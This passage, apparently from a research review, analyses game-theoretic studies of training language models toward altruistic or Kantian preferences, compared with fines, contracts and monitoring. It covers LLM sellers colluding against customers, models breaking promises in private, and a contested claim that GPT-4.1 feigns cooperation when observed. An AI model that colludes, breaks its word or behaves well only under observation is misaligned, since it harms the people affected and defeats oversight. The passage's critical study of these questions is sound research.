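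Training may have added a Kantian concern without fully removing the model's old aversion to inequality. Lu and colleagues estimate its κ at 0.41, close to the intended 0.5, but its β at 0.44 instead of the intended 0. A player with both weights, and the beliefs the model stated, would return cooperation in the second game and be nearly indifferent in the first, which is roughly what the model did. However, the estimates come from the same choices they explain, and Lu and colleagues caution that these values describe behaviour and may not reflect how the model decides.

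### A habit in the selfish version

Fixed habits are also a problem with selfish training. The version trained on selfish choices never returned cooperation in the sequential dilemma, as a selfish player should. Yet it always opened with cooperation, even though its stated beliefs implied that defecting would earn more. In the first game, it predicted that about half of all players would return cooperation and that 47% would cooperate with a defector. Under those predictions, the expected payoff was 27.5 points for cooperating and about 50 for defecting.

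Lu and colleagues suggest that the training examples caused this. They had included many payoffs for which a selfish player should open by cooperating, to distinguish selfish players from those who dislike falling behind. The model seems to have learned to open by cooperating without learning when that is correct.

The model departed further from selfish play in games it hadn't trained on. In a trust game, one player can invest money with another, who then chooses between sharing the proceeds and keeping more for itself. A selfish second player never shares, but this model shared 55% of the time. In an ultimatum game, it rejected an offer of 15 points every time, even though rejecting it left the model with only 10. Its own proposals made more sense. It predicted that others would reject unequal splits fairly often, so it always offered an equal one.

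An agent that had acquired a selfish objective would take 15 points over 10, since that choice doesn't require guessing what anyone else will do. The model had learned selfish answers for part of one game, but they didn't carry over to this simpler choice.

### Cars and prices

Lu and colleagues also tested both versions on problems that look nothing like the training game. In one, taken from research on self-driving cars, the model is asked to imagine riding with a family member or a coworker in a car that must kill either its passengers or 20 pedestrians. On a scale from 0 to 100, the selfish version's willingness to buy a car that saves the most lives was 87.5 with a coworker and 20 with a family member. The Kantian version's willingness was about 66 in both cases.

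Lu and colleagues interpret the first result as self-interest responding to higher stakes. But the model is in the car both times, so its own life is equally at risk. A selfish buyer should also want the other car, which always puts its passengers' safety first, but the selfish version's willingness to buy it was 1 with a coworker and 0 with a family member. The Kantian version hardly differed from the original GPT-4o, which gave 71 and 66. Fine-tuning clearly changed the selfish version's answers, but neither version's answers are good evidence that the intended objective carried over.

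The pricing experiment allows a more exact comparison. Two sellers repeatedly set prices for similar products. If each maximises its own profit in a single round, both charge 1.47, while a monopolist who owned both firms would charge 1.93. One set of instructions stressed long-run profit, and the other encouraged the sellers to explore and pointed out that undercutting a rival sells more. Lu and colleagues ran each combination three times, for 300 rounds, and averaged the prices over the last 20 rounds:

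| Both sellers are | Long-run profit stressed | Competition stressed |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Trained on selfish choices | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Trained on Kantian choices | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The formula predicts that the Kantian version should charge more than a selfish one when competition is stressed, although Lu and colleagues regard its lower prices, which are good for customers, as consistent with its training. Customers aren't players in this game, so a *homo moralis* seller considers what it would earn if both sellers charged the same price, and this moves its price towards the monopoly level. With κ at one half, two such sellers looking at one round at a time would settle at a price of about 1.71.

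The model may have picked up a vaguer idea of fairness from the training examples and extended it to customers. That would be a change in its values, though not the one specified in the formula. It also tended to settle on a price and keep it, which looks more like a habit than a value. When it faced the selfish version under the long-run profit instructions, it charged 1.68 and the selfish version charged 1.66, so its rigidity also helped the selfish version keep its price up. With only three runs of each pairing, small differences may not mean much.

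A designer who wants sellers that don't collude might be happy with the Kantian version's prices. But the formula didn't produce those prices, so it gives no assurance that the model would behave the same way in another market.

### Transfer to unrelated tasks

*MoralReason* (2025) argues that the long training in Tennant and colleagues' experiment, and the similarity between its training and test games, make it hard to prove that the model learned anything general. A game with new payoffs still has two players, two actions and a short description, so much of a learned routine can still work. *MoralReason* instead trains models on their moral reasoning as well as their final choices. This could teach a model when a rule applies, which Gemma2-2b apparently failed to learn. It could also teach the model to write suitable reasons for choices it makes on other grounds.

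*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) examines whether morally trained models keep behaving well when someone tries to undermine that training.

The best evidence for general transfer comes from *Pedagogical Games*, a 2026 conference paper that fine-tuned language models on games described only in numbers, then tested them in unrelated interactive environments. Harmful actions fell by up to 35%. A habit of choosing a particular label can't explain this, because the new environments had different actions. Moral vocabulary, which made models more cooperative in MoralSim, can't explain it either, because the training contained none.

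The model must have learned something broader. It may have come to care about how its actions affect others, or it may have become more cautious in general, which would also reduce harmful actions because it would act less overall. Counting useful actions that carry no risk to anyone can distinguish these explanations. The number would fall if the model had become more cautious, but not if it had only come to care about others.

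The improvement appeared after training on repeated public-goods games but not after training on two-player games of reciprocity. One possible reason is that an agent in a two-player game can do well by copying the other player's last move, a simple routine with no obvious use elsewhere. A group has no single move to copy, so the agent may have to learn how its contribution affects everyone. Whatever the reason, the result is evidence against much general transfer from Tennant and colleagues' or Lu and colleagues' training, since both used two-player dilemmas.

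The training also worked only when the environment's complexity suited the model's capability. A more capable model might therefore learn something more general from a reward that gave a 2-billion-parameter model a narrow habit, or it might learn nothing new because the same matrix game is too easy.

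## Rules, sanctions and contracts compared with changed preferences

A designer who can't be sure what training has taught an agent can assume that it is selfish and change the conditions it acts under. There are several ways to do this, and all of them leave the agent's objective as it was. For Bill and Rose, the main ones are:

- a written prohibition, which tells Bill not to keep his cap but leaves his payoffs at 4, 3, 1 and 0;
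- a blocked action, which makes keeping the cap impossible;
- a sanction, which costs him points if someone finds out that he kept it;
- an enforced contract, under which a player who keeps a cap must compensate one who gave theirs away;
- repeated play, which lets Rose respond tomorrow to what Bill does today.

A prohibition gives a selfish agent no reason to cooperate unless the agent expects it to be enforced. Without enforcement, a prohibition works only on agents that already care about following rules. A block works on any agent, but only against the forms of defection the designer anticipated. A selfish agent will then take whichever permitted action has the highest payoff. Sanctions, contracts and repetition leave the agent free to defect but change the payoff from defecting.

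### Fines and detection

Suppose Bill and Rose each lose F points if someone detects that they kept a cap, which happens with probability q. On average, keeping now earns 4 − qF if the other player gives and 1 − qF if the other keeps. Giving still earns 3 and 0. Giving is therefore at least as good in both cases when qF ≥ 1. A fine of 3 points gives these results:

| q | Average T, R, P, S | Game |
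|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, −2, 0 | cooperation dominates |
| 1/3 | 3, 3, 0, 0 | indifferent |
| 0.2 | 3.4, 3, 0.4, 0 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 0 | 4, 3, 1, 0 | prisoner's dilemma |

A regulator who catches half of all defections won't deter Bill if he believes that the figure is a fifth.

In any prisoner's dilemma, the expected fine qF must be at least T − R to deter defection against a cooperator and at least P − S to deter it against a defector. A fine that meets only one of these conditions changes the dilemma into a different game. With qF at 1.5, the matrix with the higher payoff for mutual defection (4, 3, 2, 0) becomes a stag hunt, and the one with the higher temptation payoff (5, 3, 1, 0) becomes snowdrift. A sanction can therefore also create a coordination game, even when no player cares about the other's payoff.

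A fine deters defection less when the detector sometimes accuses cooperators. If it does so with probability f, a player who gives also loses fF points on average, and the condition becomes (q − f)F ≥ 1. If the detector accused cooperators more often than defectors, the fine would make defection more attractive than it would be with no fine.

In the running game under full monitoring, a selfish Bill who faces a fine of 3 and an altruistic Bill with w = 1/2 both give, regardless of what Rose does. Once monitoring ends, the selfish Bill stops giving because his payoffs go back to 4, 3, 1 and 0, while the altruist keeps giving because his payoffs never depended on monitoring.

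### Contracts and repeated play

Suppose Bill and Rose sign a contract under which a lone defector gives t points to the lone cooperator. T falls to 4 − t, S rises to t, and the other payoffs don't change. If t is at least 1, cooperating does at least as well as defecting, whatever the other player does. With t = 2, the payoffs are T = 2, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 2, so cooperation dominates. The points stay with the players, whereas a fine may take them out of the game. But someone still has to establish who kept a cap and enforce the transfer. If the transfer is enforced only with probability q, the condition becomes qt ≥ 1.

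Repetition can do without an outside enforcer. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight that Bill puts on each round relative to the one before. It can represent his impatience or the chance that another round takes place. Rose follows a strategy called grim trigger, giving until Bill keeps once and then keeping forever. If he always gives, he earns

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

Against an opponent who follows grim trigger, a player who keeps earns 4 now and 1 in every later round, for a total of 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Giving is at least as good when δ ≥ 1/3, so two selfish players who are this patient can cooperate indefinitely if both follow grim trigger.

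The general condition is δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), which is also the threshold at which *homo moralis* cooperates with a cooperator. *Homo moralis* only imagines the other player making the same choice, whereas a partner who plays grim trigger actually matches a defection in the next round.

Repetition doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Bill and Rose can keep in every round, since neither gains by being the only one to give. If both know which round is the last, selfish players will defect in it, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Detection matters here too, since cooperation requires a δ of at least 1/2 if only half of all defections are detected.

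### The argument for institutions

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, argue that designers should rely less on agents' preferences and more on external incentives. They first note that training may leave a model with a goal that only happened to match the intended one. In one experiment they cite, agents learned a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agents ran past it to the end.

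Pierucci and colleagues add that a model may override learned rules when breaking them serves its goal. Agents that behave well separately can also settle on collusion when they interact, which tests of single agents would miss. The researchers therefore want designers to supplement training by asking which environments make compliance an agent's best response.

But a fine deters only an agent that wants what the fine takes away, so whether an institution works depends partly on the agent's goals. Pierucci and colleagues could answer that resources are useful for almost any goal, as they claim elsewhere in the paper. That answer applies to agents that plan ahead to reach their goals, but not to agents that cooperate or defect out of fixed habit, regardless of incentives.

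### A test in a simulated market

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the approach in a companion paper, also titled *Institutional AI*. Pairs of language models ran two firms that sold the same two products. Each round, the models chose how much of each product to make, and a product's price fell as its total output rose. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They couldn't talk to each other, but they could see past prices, quantities and profits.

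The test replicates a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which each firm could make one of the products for $40 a unit and the other for $50. Each product's price started at $100 and fell by 50 cents for every unit sold. Selfish firms competing in a single round would sell about 73 units of each product at about $63, and each firm would earn $1,444. If each firm made only its cheaper product and left the other to its rival, they could sell 60 units of each at $70 and earn $1,800 each. Lin and colleagues found that language models often divided the market in this way.

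Here a regulator wants to stop the firms from cooperating. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give the condition for deterring collusion as pS ≥ Δπ, where p is the probability of enforcement, S is the expected loss from sanctions and Δπ is the extra profit from collusion. At the prices above, Δπ is about $356 a round. A fine of 35% of profits would cost a colluding firm $630, so collusion would no longer raise expected profit once the chance of a fine reached about 56%.

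Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions, running each 90 times. The first had no rules. In the second, a written notice forbade collusion and market division and warned the models that someone might be monitoring their decisions. In the third, a program checked each firm's output for signs of collusion. It issued warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profits, and in some cases suspended a firm from the market. It also told each firm its current status and how to recover.

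| | No rules | Written prohibition | Monitoring and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average score, from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The researchers tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in all six possible pairings. Monitoring and sanctions lowered the average score in every pairing. The written prohibition lowered it in four pairings and raised it in two. When GPT-5 Mini was paired with itself, the score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 under the prohibition.

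The same group developed the framework, chose the fines after pilot runs and ran the test, although it fixed the rules before collecting the final results. The scoring is a larger problem. The score depends on how far each firm specialises and how far one firm dominates each product, compared with what competing firms would do. The program that issues the fines checks for the same two signs, and its notices advise firms to diversify. Two firms could therefore earn a good score by following the advice while still restricting output. If both made equal amounts of both products and kept total output at the monopoly level, they would score 0 even though customers paid monopoly prices.

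*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that prices can't establish collusion either, because collusion depends on how sellers would react to being undercut. In a real cartel, if one seller undercuts the other, the response is price cuts that make undercutting unprofitable, much as in grim trigger. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that high prices harm customers whatever reasoning produced them. The market test's score measures neither reactions nor prices. Profits did fall by about 16% under the sanctions, but some of that fall was the fines themselves.

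The results also fit correction better than deterrence. The program acted in 81 of its 90 runs and issued 427 fines, so most pairs kept doing things it punished. They may have learned from being fined or followed the advice in the notices. A condition with the same notices but no fines would show how much the fines added.

### When cooperation harms other people

Bill and Rose can swap caps without anyone else losing anything, but when two sellers cooperate, their customers are worse off. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) defines collusion among AI agents as secretive cooperation that harms another party. A social preference can prevent or encourage such collusion, depending on whose payoffs it includes.

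If each seller in Lin and colleagues' market valued the other's profit as much as its own, the two would divide the market and charge $70, as a cartel would, because that maximises their total profit. Inequality aversion that covered only the sellers would also help to sustain the cartel, since each would dislike earning more than the other by undercutting it. If the sellers gave customers' gains the same weight as profits, each would make as much of the product it can make more cheaply as its capacity of 100 units allowed, and the price would fall to $50.

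Training agents to be kinder to one another could make a market worse for everyone outside it. The designer has to decide whose interests the agents should consider, and the agents have to recognise those people even when they take no part in the game. A regulator also has to decide whose interests to protect when choosing what to punish.

Adding sellers may reduce collusion without changing the agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports price increases of 36% with three patient language-model sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five.

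### Agents under direct oversight

A regulator can also step in before a price takes effect. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez compared three methods in a repeated pricing game between two sellers: logging the agent's price without intervening, giving the agent one chance to revise it, and vetoing it. A veto brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices down to the competitive level. Revision worked best on DeepSeek-Chat V3, whose prices fell below that level. GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices above the competitive level under all three methods.

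GPT-5.4 mini priced just under the limit, as one would expect of a selfish agent that takes its next best option when its favourite is blocked. DeepSeek-Chat V3 priced above the limit, as if it were a target to exceed, which is harder to explain by profit alone.

These results make it less likely that one institution will work on every agent. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues saw improvement in all six of their pairings, but Anto and Vazquez found that the best method differed between models. A regulator may therefore have to test each new model.

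### Four mechanisms compared

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ways of helping selfish agents cooperate. They told six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, to maximise their own points in four dilemmas: a prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a three-player public-goods game and the traveler's dilemma, in which players gain by slightly undercutting each other.

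They tested repetition, contracts, reputation and mediation. With reputation, an agent meets a new partner each round and sees a record of that partner's past behaviour. With a mediator, players can let a third party choose for them according to a published plan. In the running game, the mediator could give for both players if both delegate, and keep for a player who delegates alone. Delegating then never earns Bill less than keeping, and if Rose delegates too, it earns him 3 instead of 1.

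The agents designed the contracts and mediators themselves, then voted on which proposal to use. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation they achieved, from 0% (everyone defected) to 100% (everyone cooperated). For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
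|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including the history of past partners | 23% | not tested |
| Reputation, partner's own history only | 32% | not tested |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, every model defected consistently except GPT-4o, the oldest, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Selection drove GPT-4o out. With repetition, a mediator or a contract, selection increased cooperation because cooperating had become profitable. These mechanisms have an advantage over altruism, which selfish partners can exploit.

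Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediators, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all sustain full cooperation, as long as another round is likely enough for the mechanisms that depend on future rounds. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under each of them. For example, Bill and Rose can reject every contract. Agents therefore still face the same problem as in a stag hunt, which may partly explain why mechanisms with similar guarantees produced such different results. Reputation did particularly badly. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history.

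The experiment also left out the problem of detecting defection. Histories were accurate, mediators did what they had promised and contract payments went through automatically. Outside a simulation, someone has to build and run a system that ensures all this. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could also help agents collude. For example, the kind of contract that stops Bill from keeping his cap could also stop a seller from cutting its price.

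### When agents have to punish each other

Without a regulator, the agents have to punish defection themselves, which usually lowers the punisher's own payoff. This creates a second dilemma, because each agent does better if the others do the punishing.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied this with sets of seven copies of the same language model. In each of 15 rounds, every agent chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that didn't, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into its group's pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and shared it equally among the group's members. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend one token to take three from another member, or to give another member one.

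Enforcement could have been cheap. When all seven agents were in the group with sanctions, one that paid in nothing gained about 15.4 tokens compared with paying in all 20. If each of the other six had spent one token on punishing it, it would have lost 18. The table compares four of the models with people in an earlier experiment of the same kind:

| | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments for each reward |
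|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% in the final rounds | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o1-mini, generally cooperated less than the others. This contrast may be out of date, because all of these models are from 2024 or early 2025, and Tewolde and colleagues found that newer models defect with or without reasoning when there is no mechanism.

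The last column shows that models and people sustained cooperation differently. GPT-4o agents contributed fewer than 15 tokens almost half the time and hardly ever punished one another for it, so their contributions probably came more from a general tendency to cooperate than from fear of sanctions. Rare punishment alone wouldn't rule out deterrence, because a group that already cooperates doesn't need to punish anyone.

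Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, compared a public-goods game with and without punishment. In earlier experiments with people, the option to punish had raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20. Teo tested six sizes of one model family, Qwen 2.5, and the option lowered final-round contributions at every size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens.

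Part of the explanation may be that three of the six model sizes tended to punish the agents that contributed most. This is the case where f is larger than q, so a selfish agent loses more by contributing more. The largest model punished low contributors instead, yet its contributions still fell slightly. The study is a working draft on an older model family, and Teo's program counted any answer it couldn't read as a decision not to punish. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a sanction will work on AI agents because it works on people.

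### The case for changing preferences

Changed preferences can work without anyone detecting defection. An altruist with w above 1/3 gives in the running game even when q is 0, when no contract exists and when it will never meet Rose again. Someone who cares about the harm itself may also avoid forms of it that no regulator has listed, which a firm that only wants to avoid fines has no reason to do.

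Sanctions can also weaken people's willingness to cooperate, which economists call crowding out. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten Israeli day-care centres where some parents collected their children late. Six of the centres introduced a small fine. Late collections there roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents may have come to see lateness as a service they could buy.

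Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, found something similar in the laboratory. One player chose how much to give another, who could first require a small minimum. Most givers gave less when the other player required a minimum, apparently because they took the requirement as a sign of distrust.

In the running game, a weak sanction can be worse than none if it displaces altruism. Suppose Bill is an altruist with w = 1/2, so he gives without any sanction. A fine of 3 with a detection probability of 0.2 takes 0.6 points from a defector on average. If Bill's altruism survives the fine, he still gives. If he comes to see the fine as a fee for keeping both caps, his altruism no longer counts, and he keeps them because he expects 3.4 points for keeping and 3 for giving.

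It is unclear whether AI agents respond this way. An agent whose objective gives a fixed weight to Rose's payoff would just add the fine to its calculation. One with Rabin's preferences might well react badly to control, since it judges others by their intentions. The fall in contributions in Teo's study looks like crowding out. But if the models had resented the implied distrust, calling the sanction "punishment" should have lowered contributions more than neutral words such as "deduction" did, and Teo found that it did not do so consistently.

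If crowding out doesn't occur, preferences and sanctions can support each other. When Bill gives, he loses 1 point and Rose gains 3, so if he puts weight w on her payoff, an expected fine of 1 − 3w is enough to make him give. At w = 0.2, which is too low to make him give without a fine, a fine of 3 works with a detection probability of about 13%, compared with 33% if he were selfish. A designer who is unsure how well training worked could use both, setting the fine high enough for a selfish agent wherever detection is possible and relying on the trained preference elsewhere.

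| Approach | What it changes | When cooperation pays in the running game | What it relies on | If nobody is watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prohibition | the instructions | when the agent minds breaking rules enough | preferences the agent already has | depends on those preferences |
| Blocked action | the available actions | always, because defection is impossible | recognising defection in advance | works while the block holds |
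| Sanction | the payoff from detected defection | qF ≥ 1 | an accurate detector and a penalty the agent cares about | the dilemma returns |
| Enforced contract | payments between the players | t ≥ 1, if payment is certain | agreement, a record of actions and an enforcer | the dilemma returns |
| Repeated play | the payoff from later rounds | δ ≥ 1/3, against grim trigger | a partner who notices defection and responds | the dilemma returns |
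| Altruism | the value placed on the other's payoff | w ≥ 1/3 | training that produced the intended objective | cooperation continues |
| Inequity aversion | the value placed on unequal outcomes | β ≥ 1/4, with enough trust in the other player | the same, in both players | cooperation continues while trust lasts |

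## Evidence that cooperation depends on being observed

An altruist who gives for the other player's sake has no reason to stop when nobody is looking. But experiments with people have found that some generosity stops once the giver has a way to avoid looking selfish. Researchers have begun to look for the same pattern in language models.

### Looking away

In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) let people either take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. Of 19 people, 74% chose the equal split.

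In a second version, the chooser still got $6 or $5, but chance decided what the stranger got. Half the time the stranger's payoffs were the same as before, and half the time they were swapped, so that taking $6 left the stranger $5 and taking $5 left only $1. Choosers could click a button to find out for free which case they were in. About 44% didn't click. Among the 16 people who in fact faced the original payoffs, only 38% chose the equal split.

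Someone who cared how much the stranger got would have looked before taking the $6. Taking it without looking isn't unfair in itself, because when people don't look, the stranger gets $3 on average whichever option they choose. People were also less fair when the stranger couldn't be sure how the choice had led to the outcome. Dana and colleagues conclude that many people behave fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, either to others or to themselves.

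The groups were small, but the finding has held up. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed it in a double-blind experiment, a design that normally stops even the experimenters from linking a choice to a person. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 56 treatment effects from similar experiments, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. About 40% of participants avoided the information, and altruistic behaviour fell by 15.6 percentage points, less than half the fall in the original experiment.

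A dislike of appearing unfair can be hard to tell from a dislike of unfairness. Suppose Bill loses 2 points of effective payoff when others see him leave with both caps. In public, his T, R, P and S are 2, 3, 1 and 0, which is a stag hunt. In private, his T goes back to 4. If Bill were instead averse to inequality with a β of one half, his T would be 2 in both settings. In public, either version of Bill would swap caps with a partner he trusted.

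If Bill only minds being seen defecting, he is a masked defector by the definitions used here, though he may never have planned to deceive anyone. His discomfort works like a fine he imposes on himself, and like other fines, it depends on detection.

Someone who only cares about not appearing unfair to himself is harder to detect, because he may not behave differently when watched more closely. The people who didn't click were avoiding information, and an AI agent might similarly act fairly when its instructions spell out the harm but selfishly when it would have to open a file to find out. The experiments below mostly vary who can see the agent, so they wouldn't detect this.

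### Generous bots and public contributions

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) claim in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* that GPT-4.1 hides its defection when other players can see what it does. They ran 108 public-goods games, each with ten players and ten rounds. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 each played in a third of the games, always with copies of themselves.

Every player started with 10 tokens and decided each round what share of its wealth to put into a common pot. The program tripled the pot and divided it equally, so each token put in returned 0.3 to the giver and 2.7 to the other nine players together. Players carried their tokens over from one round to the next.

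Hu and colleagues varied three other things:

- None, one or two of the players were simple bots that put in everything they had in every round.
- Players saw either what each individual had contributed or only the group's average.
- Players knew that the game would last ten rounds, or were told that it would continue indefinitely.

The researchers did not train any of the models. The bots only gave the models examples to react to during play. "Public" meant visible to the other players, and the researchers recorded everything in both conditions.

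With DeepSeek-V3, the reference model used by Hu and colleagues, contributions fell by about 3 percentage points of wealth a round when there were no bots and only the average contribution was shown. Adding one bot almost stopped the decline, and with two bots contributions rose by about 1 point a round. Showing individual contributions stopped the decline without any bots. GPT-4.1 contributed more at the start and then cut back faster, while Gemini's contributions were the most likely to grow.

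Visibility made a difference, but it did more than expose free riders. An agent that sees individual contributions can respond to them, and it knows that others can respond to its own. Without hiding anything, a selfish agent might contribute in public to encourage the others, and an agent that cooperates only with cooperators might contribute because it can see who they are.

The rule about wealth gives selfish agents another reason to contribute. A token in the pot makes the other nine players richer, and they put some of that extra wealth into later pots. If they put in half of what they own every round, no matter what the agent does, then working backwards from the last round shows that a purely selfish agent earns most by contributing everything in the first eight rounds and nothing in the last two. A single round is a social dilemma, but the early rounds may not be for an agent that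 looks ahead.

### Splitting a contribution into three parts

Before each decision, the models also predicted what share the others would contribute on average. Hu and colleagues used the prediction to split each contribution into three parts:

own contribution = others' actual average + belief error + strategic deviation

An agent's belief error is its prediction of the others' average contribution minus the actual average, and its strategic deviation is its own contribution minus its prediction. If the others contribute 70% on average, and an agent predicts 60% and contributes 55%, its belief error is −10 points and its strategic deviation is −5. Hu and colleagues interpret a negative deviation as free riding on the cooperation the agent expects.

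With two bots in the group, the belief error fell by 5.0 points and the strategic deviation by 4.1. Hu and colleagues infer that the models were sceptical of the bots' generosity and took advantage of it. They say the better environment raised contributions, which concealed a decline in the models' own willingness to cooperate.

Much of this is arithmetic, however. The two parts add up to an agent's contribution minus the average contribution of the other nine players. In a group without bots, this sum averages zero because the models' average contribution equals the average contribution of the players around them. Bots contribute everything, so they raise the average that each model faces, but they aren't counted among the models. With two bots, the sum must average minus two ninths of the share the models hold back. If the models contribute 59% and hold back 41%, the sum must average −9.1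 points, which is what the two reported effects add up to.

The models could therefore have behaved just as before and still seemed more pessimistic, more selfish or both. Both numbers would have stayed at zero only if the models had matched the bots and given everything. However, the way the gap divides between the two parts shows that the models' predictions accounted for only some of the bots' effect on the average.

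Hu and colleagues also counted words in the models' written reasoning. When two bots were present, words about risk fell from 0.83 to 0.80 per 100 characters and words about self-interest fell from 1.31 to 1.29, while words about cooperation stayed at 1.75. They take this as a sign that the models complied without adopting a norm. The differences are tiny, though some are statistically significant because there were so many texts. A word count also doesn't show whether a model would defect if it thought it was unobserved.

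### Did GPT-4.1 hide its defection?

The exception to the negative deviations was GPT-4.1, which contributed more than it expected the other players to when contributions were public and two bots were present. Hu and colleagues call this a "Chameleon Effect" and think the model was feigning altruism under scrutiny. They attribute this to a tendency to seek approval that it learned from human feedback.

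The effect specific to this combination is +0.038, or just under 4% of the agent's wealth. It comes from six games with 48 GPT-4.1 agents, which ran with randomness set to zero and so were probably near-copies of one another. By the arithmetic above, if the deviation was positive on average, the belief error must have been strongly negative, so GPT-4.1 was underestimating the other players by a good deal. Its "super-cooperation" may reflect its low predictions as much as its contributions.

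An agent that only hides its defection should stop cooperating when nobody can see or respond. Hu and colleagues ran a final round that comes close to testing this. Each agent had ten tokens and played once more, with nine strangers. There were no bots, no record of past contributions and no later rounds. The agent kept only its last summary of what it believed about other players.

Across all agents, earlier experience with the bots made no significant difference. The differences between models were much larger. DeepSeek-V3 contributed about 4.1 tokens, Gemini contributed a lot and GPT-4.1 contributed very little. Gemini's generosity with strangers looks like unconditional altruism or a cooperative habit, although an earlier version of the model cooperated only 18% of the time in Backmann and colleagues' neutral games.

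In the final round, when they were no longer observed, the GPT-4.1 agents that had played in public with two bots contributed about 2.1 tokens more than the separate effects of their model and treatment would predict. Hu and colleagues explain this as the persistence of a "strategic mask". Yet they also cite GPT-4.1's return to self-interest, once scrutiny ended, as confirmation that it had been pretending. If both staying generous and turning selfish count as evidence of pretending, the final round can't test whether the agents were pretending.

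A simpler explanation is that these agents had learned to expect more from other people. Their summaries came from groups in which they could see two players giving everything, and an agent that cooperates when it expects others to cooperate would give more after reading such a summary. Habit could also explain why they gave more.

GPT-4.1's low contributions elsewhere in the final round aren't good evidence of masking either. That round removed the bots, familiar partners, future rounds and accumulation of wealth all at once. A selfish agent that had contributed because contributing raised its payoff would stop once it no longer did, without any change in its goals or any need to conceal them.

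### Promises broken in private

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what models do privately after a public promise. They tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on six one-shot games with three to five players. They told each model what it and the others had publicly announced, then asked for its actual choice. Across models and games, the choice differed from the announcement 56.6% of the time.

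Shi and colleagues assigned these promises instead of letting the models make their own, so that every model faced the same situations. They argue that a model willing to break an assigned promise would probably break its own too. That is a guess, since a model might treat a promise it had reasoned its way to differently from one written in its prompt. The prompt also told the model to maximise its payout, so keeping a promise that lowered the payout meant disregarding an instruction. Like Hu and colleagues, Shi and colleagues hadn't trained any social preference into the models.

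One of the six was a public-goods game in which players could contribute up to 5 tokens. With three players, each token returned half a token to the giver. The assigned promises were spread evenly from 0 to 5, so a model that always contributed nothing would break five sixths of them, or 83%. In groups of three, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B all broke 83% of their assigned promises, which means they contributed less than promised every time the promise was above zero.

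A selfish player would do the same in front of an audience, because in a one-shot game nobody can retaliate. Shi and colleagues did not include a condition in which the other players would see the final choice, or one that penalised breaking a promise. Their results therefore show that promises had little influence on models instructed to maximise payout, but not that privacy made the models less honest.

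The smaller Qwen3-30B kept every promise in the three-player public-goods game, but this looks more like fixed habit than a concern for keeping its word. In the weakest-link game, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so a player who has promised more than the lowest effort can cut back to that level without reducing anyone else's reward. With three players, Qwen3-30B left such opportunities unused in 81% of its decisions and departed from its promises only 3% of the time. It seems to have repeated the number it announced whether or not doing so helped anyone.

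Shi and colleagues also sorted the broken promises by who gained. When breaking a promise would help the model without hurting the group, models broke it 72.9% of the time. When breaking it would help the model at the group's expense, they broke it 38.4% of the time. The gap may reflect some concern for others, but the two kinds of opportunity come mostly from different games, so other differences between those games could also explain it.

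GPT-5.1 read the reasons models gave for 20,428 broken promises and rated how aware each model seemed of what it was doing. It gave its highest rating to reasoning that mentioned privacy, expected others to deviate too or analysed the game. Most models usually got low ratings and often didn't mention the promise at all. A model hiding its defection would have to consider whether anyone could find out. The models were only asked for brief reasons and may have left such thoughts out, but their explanations look more like simple payoff-seeking than hidden defection.

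### When punishments are hidden

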